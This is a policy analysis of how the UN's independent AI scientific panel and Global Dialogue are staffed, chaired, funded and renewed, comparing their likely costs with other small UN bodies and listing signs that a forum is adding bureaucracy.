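The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets up both the AI panel and the Global Dialogue in only four pages. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They took their seats in February 2026, so their terms should end in early 2029. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees may not join. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and afterwards, but the text does not require the disclosures to be public. The panel's yearly report must leave out military AI, but the panel may add briefs on particular themes.

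The dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN meeting. Its first session was beside AI for Good, a yearly AI summit in Geneva. The next, in New York in May 2027, will be beside a UN forum on science and technology for development. The dialogue therefore doesn't need a separate venue, and many of the delegates would be coming anyway.

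The resolution asks the Secretary-General to supply staff "within existing resources and mandates". United Nations (2026) lists four bodies that provide the staff: the Secretary-General's own office, the digital office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) says that ITU and UNESCO coordinated the work for the first session.

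The UN does not seem to have published an annual cost for the panel or the dialogue. The Assembly's rules call for a cost estimate when a draft resolution would require new spending, but none appears to be public for this one. In September 2024 the Secretariat warned members that five paragraphs of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that promised both bodies, would have resource implications, according to a UN document.

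Other small UN bodies give a rough idea of a forum's likely cost. In 2024 the Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to report by 2027 on the effects of a nuclear war. The United Nations' *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) estimates its cost at $61,400 in 2025, $109,800 in 2026 and $128,900 in 2027. That covers translation, video links, webcasts and the chair's travel, but no new staff posts for the panel. Extra meetings for an existing working group needed $51,900 for webcasts and video in 2025, according to a United Nations account of the budget debate. A United Nations news summary puts the proposed 2025 budget for a special envoy against Islamophobia at $870,000.

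| Body | What the money covers | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic radiation committee | Eight posts, consultants, running costs | $1,193,800 (2025) |
| Envoy against Islamophobia | Support for the envoy, including new posts | $870,000 (proposed, 2025) |
| Nuclear war panel | Translation, video, webcasts, travel | $128,900 (2027, its dearest year) |
| Extra working-group meetings | Video and webcasts | $51,900 (2025) |
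| AI panel and Global Dialogue | Borrowed staff and voluntary gifts | No published figure |

The most expensive of these costs about 0.03% of the UN's regular budget, and the American share would be about $263,000. The direct cost is therefore a weak argument against a small forum. The stronger objection is that a forum may create work for officials and diplomats that doesn't appear in any budget.

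### Borrowed staff or a dedicated secretariat

Borrowing staff saves the salaries of a new office. One post costs roughly $120,000 a year, on the atomic committee's figures. But officials on loan have less time for their usual work. If twelve people each spent a quarter of their year on a forum, the UN would be using three posts' worth of labour, or about $360,000 a year, that no budget would show. Their departments will also find it harder to cover for them after the cuts of 2026.

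The office that lends the staff has its own aims. In June 2025 the atomic committee complained that UNEP was moving from supporting the committee's work to expecting the committee to serve UNEP's programme. The committee saw this as a threat to its independence. The memorandum on how the two should work together dated from 1977, and much of it was out of date. The auditors' only recommendation was a new document setting out who does what and how to handle complaints. A forum could have such a document from the first day at almost no cost.

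A government's dispute with the lending agency can also affect its dealings with the forum. The United States has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, and may not want UNESCO officials handling a report on an accident in an American laboratory.

Offices that lend staff to a forum can also use this to argue for hiring more, so they may grow even if the forum has no staff of its own. The Secretary-General's plans for the digital office included ten new posts. According to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, the Assembly's advisory committee on budgets recommended against them because posts converted from other uses would be enough at first, but it also recommended reassessing the office's needs in the next budget.

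The forum would probably work best with two or three permanent officials, and specialists on loan for each meeting. At the atomic committee's rates, the officials would cost $240,000 to $360,000 a year. They could keep the records and the list of contacts, and would answer to the forum.

### Rotating co-chairs or a permanent head

The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session of the Global Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the summary. Their own governments already pay them, which saves the UN a senior salary, and the UN also avoids a fight over appointing a permanent head. A permanent head usually also needs assistants. For example, the proposed envoy against Islamophobia was to be an official keeping his existing job, but the $870,000 still included new posts to support him.

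Because the co-chairs change every year, each new pair has to learn the subject and get to know the delegations. Rotation can also produce a chair who doesn't suit the task. Estonia, which supplied one of the 2026 co-chairs, is among Russia's sharpest critics in Europe. That matters little at a two-day conference with thousands of people, but Russia would be unlikely to choose an Estonian to hear a confidential account of an accident.

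A forum can have continuity without a permanent post if a national diplomat chairs it for several years. Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired the UN's cyber talks from 2021 until governments agreed on a permanent mechanism in 2025. He had time to learn what each delegation would accept, and there was no post to abolish when the talks ended.

### A chair's summary or a negotiated text

A chair can write a summary in a few days, and no government has to agree with it. The main expense is translation. The estimate for the nuclear war panel includes $43,200 for a 15,000-word document in the UN's six official languages, or $2.88 a word. At that rate, a 5,000-word summary would cost about $14,400.

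Negotiating a text takes far more work, mostly by diplomats. The consultations on resolution 79/325 began on 17 January 2025, and delegations had held or scheduled five readings of the draft by 12 May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The Assembly adopted it on 26 August. If fifty delegations each gave ten working days of one diplomat's time, the four-page resolution took two years of work. The result was a text that all the governments had accepted. A summary doesn't have that standing, and delegates can quote the parts they like, as others accused Russia of doing in November 2026.

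A summary is nearly always enough for a forum that only exchanges information. But the 2025 resolution requires the co-chairs of the New York session to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. So by its second meeting, the dialogue will have moved from a summary towards a negotiated text, without anyone founding a new body. The negotiators may produce something useful, but they will need drafts, more meetings and officials to prepare them.

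### Voluntary or regular funding

Voluntary funding lets willing governments start at once, and a government that dislikes the forum pays nothing. But it also gives donors influence. Belhaj describes how money reserved for donors' favoured themes encourages UN agencies to expand into whatever subjects attract funding. A forum could likewise hold a session on AI in farming rather than one on laboratory accidents because only the farming session had a donor.

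Resolution 79/325 invites companies and foundations, as well as states, to contribute funds, so an AI developer could help pay for a meeting about its own accidents. Contributions must be public, but the panel's preliminary report did not give the amounts. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* says trust in both bodies requires predictable resources and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

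Regular funding spreads the cost over every member and makes it harder for one donor to choose the agenda. It also costs poor states little, because UN rules limit a least developed country's share to 0.01% of the budget. Zambia would pay at most about $120 a year towards a secretariat the size of the atomic committee's. But the Assembly has to approve the money, and the members have to pay it. The atomic committee had both a regular budget and a voluntary trust fund, but in 2026 the hiring freeze kept regular posts empty just as the trust fund ran out.

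A forum could pay its core staff from the regular budget and use donations only for travel and extra meetings. The staff should pool the donations, publish the amounts and accept no more than, say, a fifth of the total from any one donor. This limit would cost the forum some money, but the forum would survive if any one donor left.

### A sunset clause or open renewal

A sunset clause ends a body on a fixed date unless governments vote to keep it. The resolution on AI has a weaker provision, under which the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue the panel's and the dialogue's terms when it reviews the compact in the session that opens in September 2027. The text does not provide for either to close if governments decide nothing, and it requires the dialogue to meet every year. The three-year limit applies to the panel's members, whom the Assembly can replace, not to the panel itself.

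Governments will find it hard to end either one. ITU reports that more than 500 of the written submissions before the first dialogue asked for the process to continue. That was up to a third of the total, though people who thought the dialogue a waste of time probably did not send a submission.

Belhaj would end every panel and envoy automatically unless member states can identify a gap that no existing institution can fill. But automatic endings would weaken bodies that need to last. Suppose the Assembly had created the atomic committee for five years at a time, with a 90% chance of renewal each time. The committee would have had only a 23% chance of surviving the fourteen renewals it would have faced by now. Staff would also have looked for other jobs before each vote.

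The voting rule for renewal matters as much as the renewal date. If renewal requires consensus, one hostile government can close the forum when its work becomes inconvenient. A simple majority of the Assembly would be safer. A body with a single task can end when it finishes that task, as with the nuclear war panel and its final report in 2027.

### Delegates who cannot afford to come

Zambia abstained on the Russian AI draft in November 2026 because no money had been secured for poorer countries to take part, according to EconoTimes. When the Assembly created the dialogue, Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, had already called for the "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping how the world governs AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

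The resolution only encourages donors to offer travel support. If forty of the poorest countries each sent two specialists to New York at $5,000 a person, the travel would cost $400,000, more than the nuclear war panel is expected to cost over three years. A forum that leaves travel out of its budget looks cheaper because countries such as Zambia have to pay for it themselves or not attend.

The missions in New York could send a diplomat instead, but the engineer who noticed a foreign AI agent in a hospital's records would not be at the meeting. The other governments would then miss the information that was supposed to justify universal membership.

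If one donor pays for sixty of those eighty specialists, it can decide which countries hear the discussion. Even if the donor asks for nothing in return, governments that hope it will pay for their specialists next year may be careful not to offend it.

UN rules limit how much video links can help. In 2024 the Secretariat told governments that it had no mandate to service virtual meetings with remote simultaneous interpretation. It estimated that video links without interpreters would cost $46,000 a year for twenty meetings of the nuclear war panel. A specialist who speaks only French or Portuguese would therefore gain little from such a link. The Assembly could change the rule, which might help poor states more than another appeal to donors would.

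### What nobody remembers

A standing forum is supposed to give governments a reason to be honest, because a government that lies about an accident must face the same people again. With rotating chairs and borrowed staff, those people may have changed. If half of the officials who run one session leave before the next, only one in eight of the original team remains after three such changes. A dedicated team that loses a fifth of its members each time would still have about half of its original members.

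Written records help less with private matters than with public ones, because a government may have admitted something on condition that nobody wrote it down. When the atomic committee's secretary left in February 2026, the deputy took over, so at least one person who knew the work stayed. A forum whose only permanent feature is a place in the UN calendar would have no deputy to provide that continuity.

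### Using the bodies that exist

Using an existing institution reduces several of these problems. Ryan advises the next Secretary-General to "consolidate and elevate" the UN's AI mechanisms instead of creating parallel ones. He also wants envoys to represent the Secretary-General personally rather than become an extension of the bureaucracy.

The advice is sensible, but his examples are poor because neither is a place where governments could compare accident reports. The High-level Advisory Body on AI has already closed, and the UN Group on the Information Society is where UN agencies coordinate with one another. Although he wants fewer structures, he asks in the same policy brief for an additional one, a standing early-warning mechanism that would brief the Security Council and the Assembly and report publicly.

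Belhaj would leave technical leadership to the specialised agencies and finance to the development banks, and have the Secretariat stop trying to run their work. He also warns against adding another layer of coordination wherever organisations overlap. The AI dialogue's joint secretariat, with four organisations supporting a two-day meeting, is the kind of layer he warns against, although it was an inexpensive way to start.

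His rule works well where an agency has both the specialists and the member countries that a discussion needs. The World Health Organization has the specialists for pandemics, but the United States left it in January 2026. If the UN left every discussion of epidemics to that agency, it would exclude a country with many of the world's most advanced laboratories. The Secretary-General could still invite American officials to a separate meeting and ask the agency's scientists to attend as advisers, which would not require a new institution.

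No existing UN agency is ready to take on AI. ITU has expertise in networks and standards, and UNESCO in ethics and education, but neither investigates failures of advanced models. Giving one of them the task would avoid creating a new agency, but that agency would still have to hire people who understand the systems. A limited mandate also does not guarantee that the great powers will agree. The United States voted against appointing the AI panel's members, even though the panel has no power and no staff of its own.

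### Signs that a forum is adding bureaucracy

Governments can call almost any body lean on the day they create it. These questions are harder to evade:

- **What stops when the forum starts?** Its sponsors should name a meeting, report or post that will end. In the budget statements for both the nuclear war panel and the atomic committee's 2018 request, the Secretariat wrote that it could not identify anything to drop.
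- **How many people work on it, including those on loan?** The count should be in full-time posts and should cover the host agencies. More than eight would exceed the atomic committee's whole secretariat.
- **Does "within existing resources" mean what it says?** In 2018 governments used the phrase when they asked for more support for the atomic committee, and the Secretariat replied that it needed another $24,900 a year to upgrade one post.
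- **What does each session ask for next?** A list of contacts or an agreed reporting form is a good sign. A request for another report, consultation or working group is a bad one if nobody can say which decision it will inform.
- **How many subjects does it cover?** The resolution on the AI dialogue already names seven, from safety to open-source software. If the list lengthens before governments have finished anything on it, the forum is growing.
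- **What happens if nobody votes?** If the forum continues, it has a review date and not a sunset clause.
- **Has anyone used it?** After three years, its staff should be able to count the warnings that governments sent through it and the hours each took to arrive, even if the contents stay secret. If the only figures they can offer are for attendance and documents, governments should let it close.
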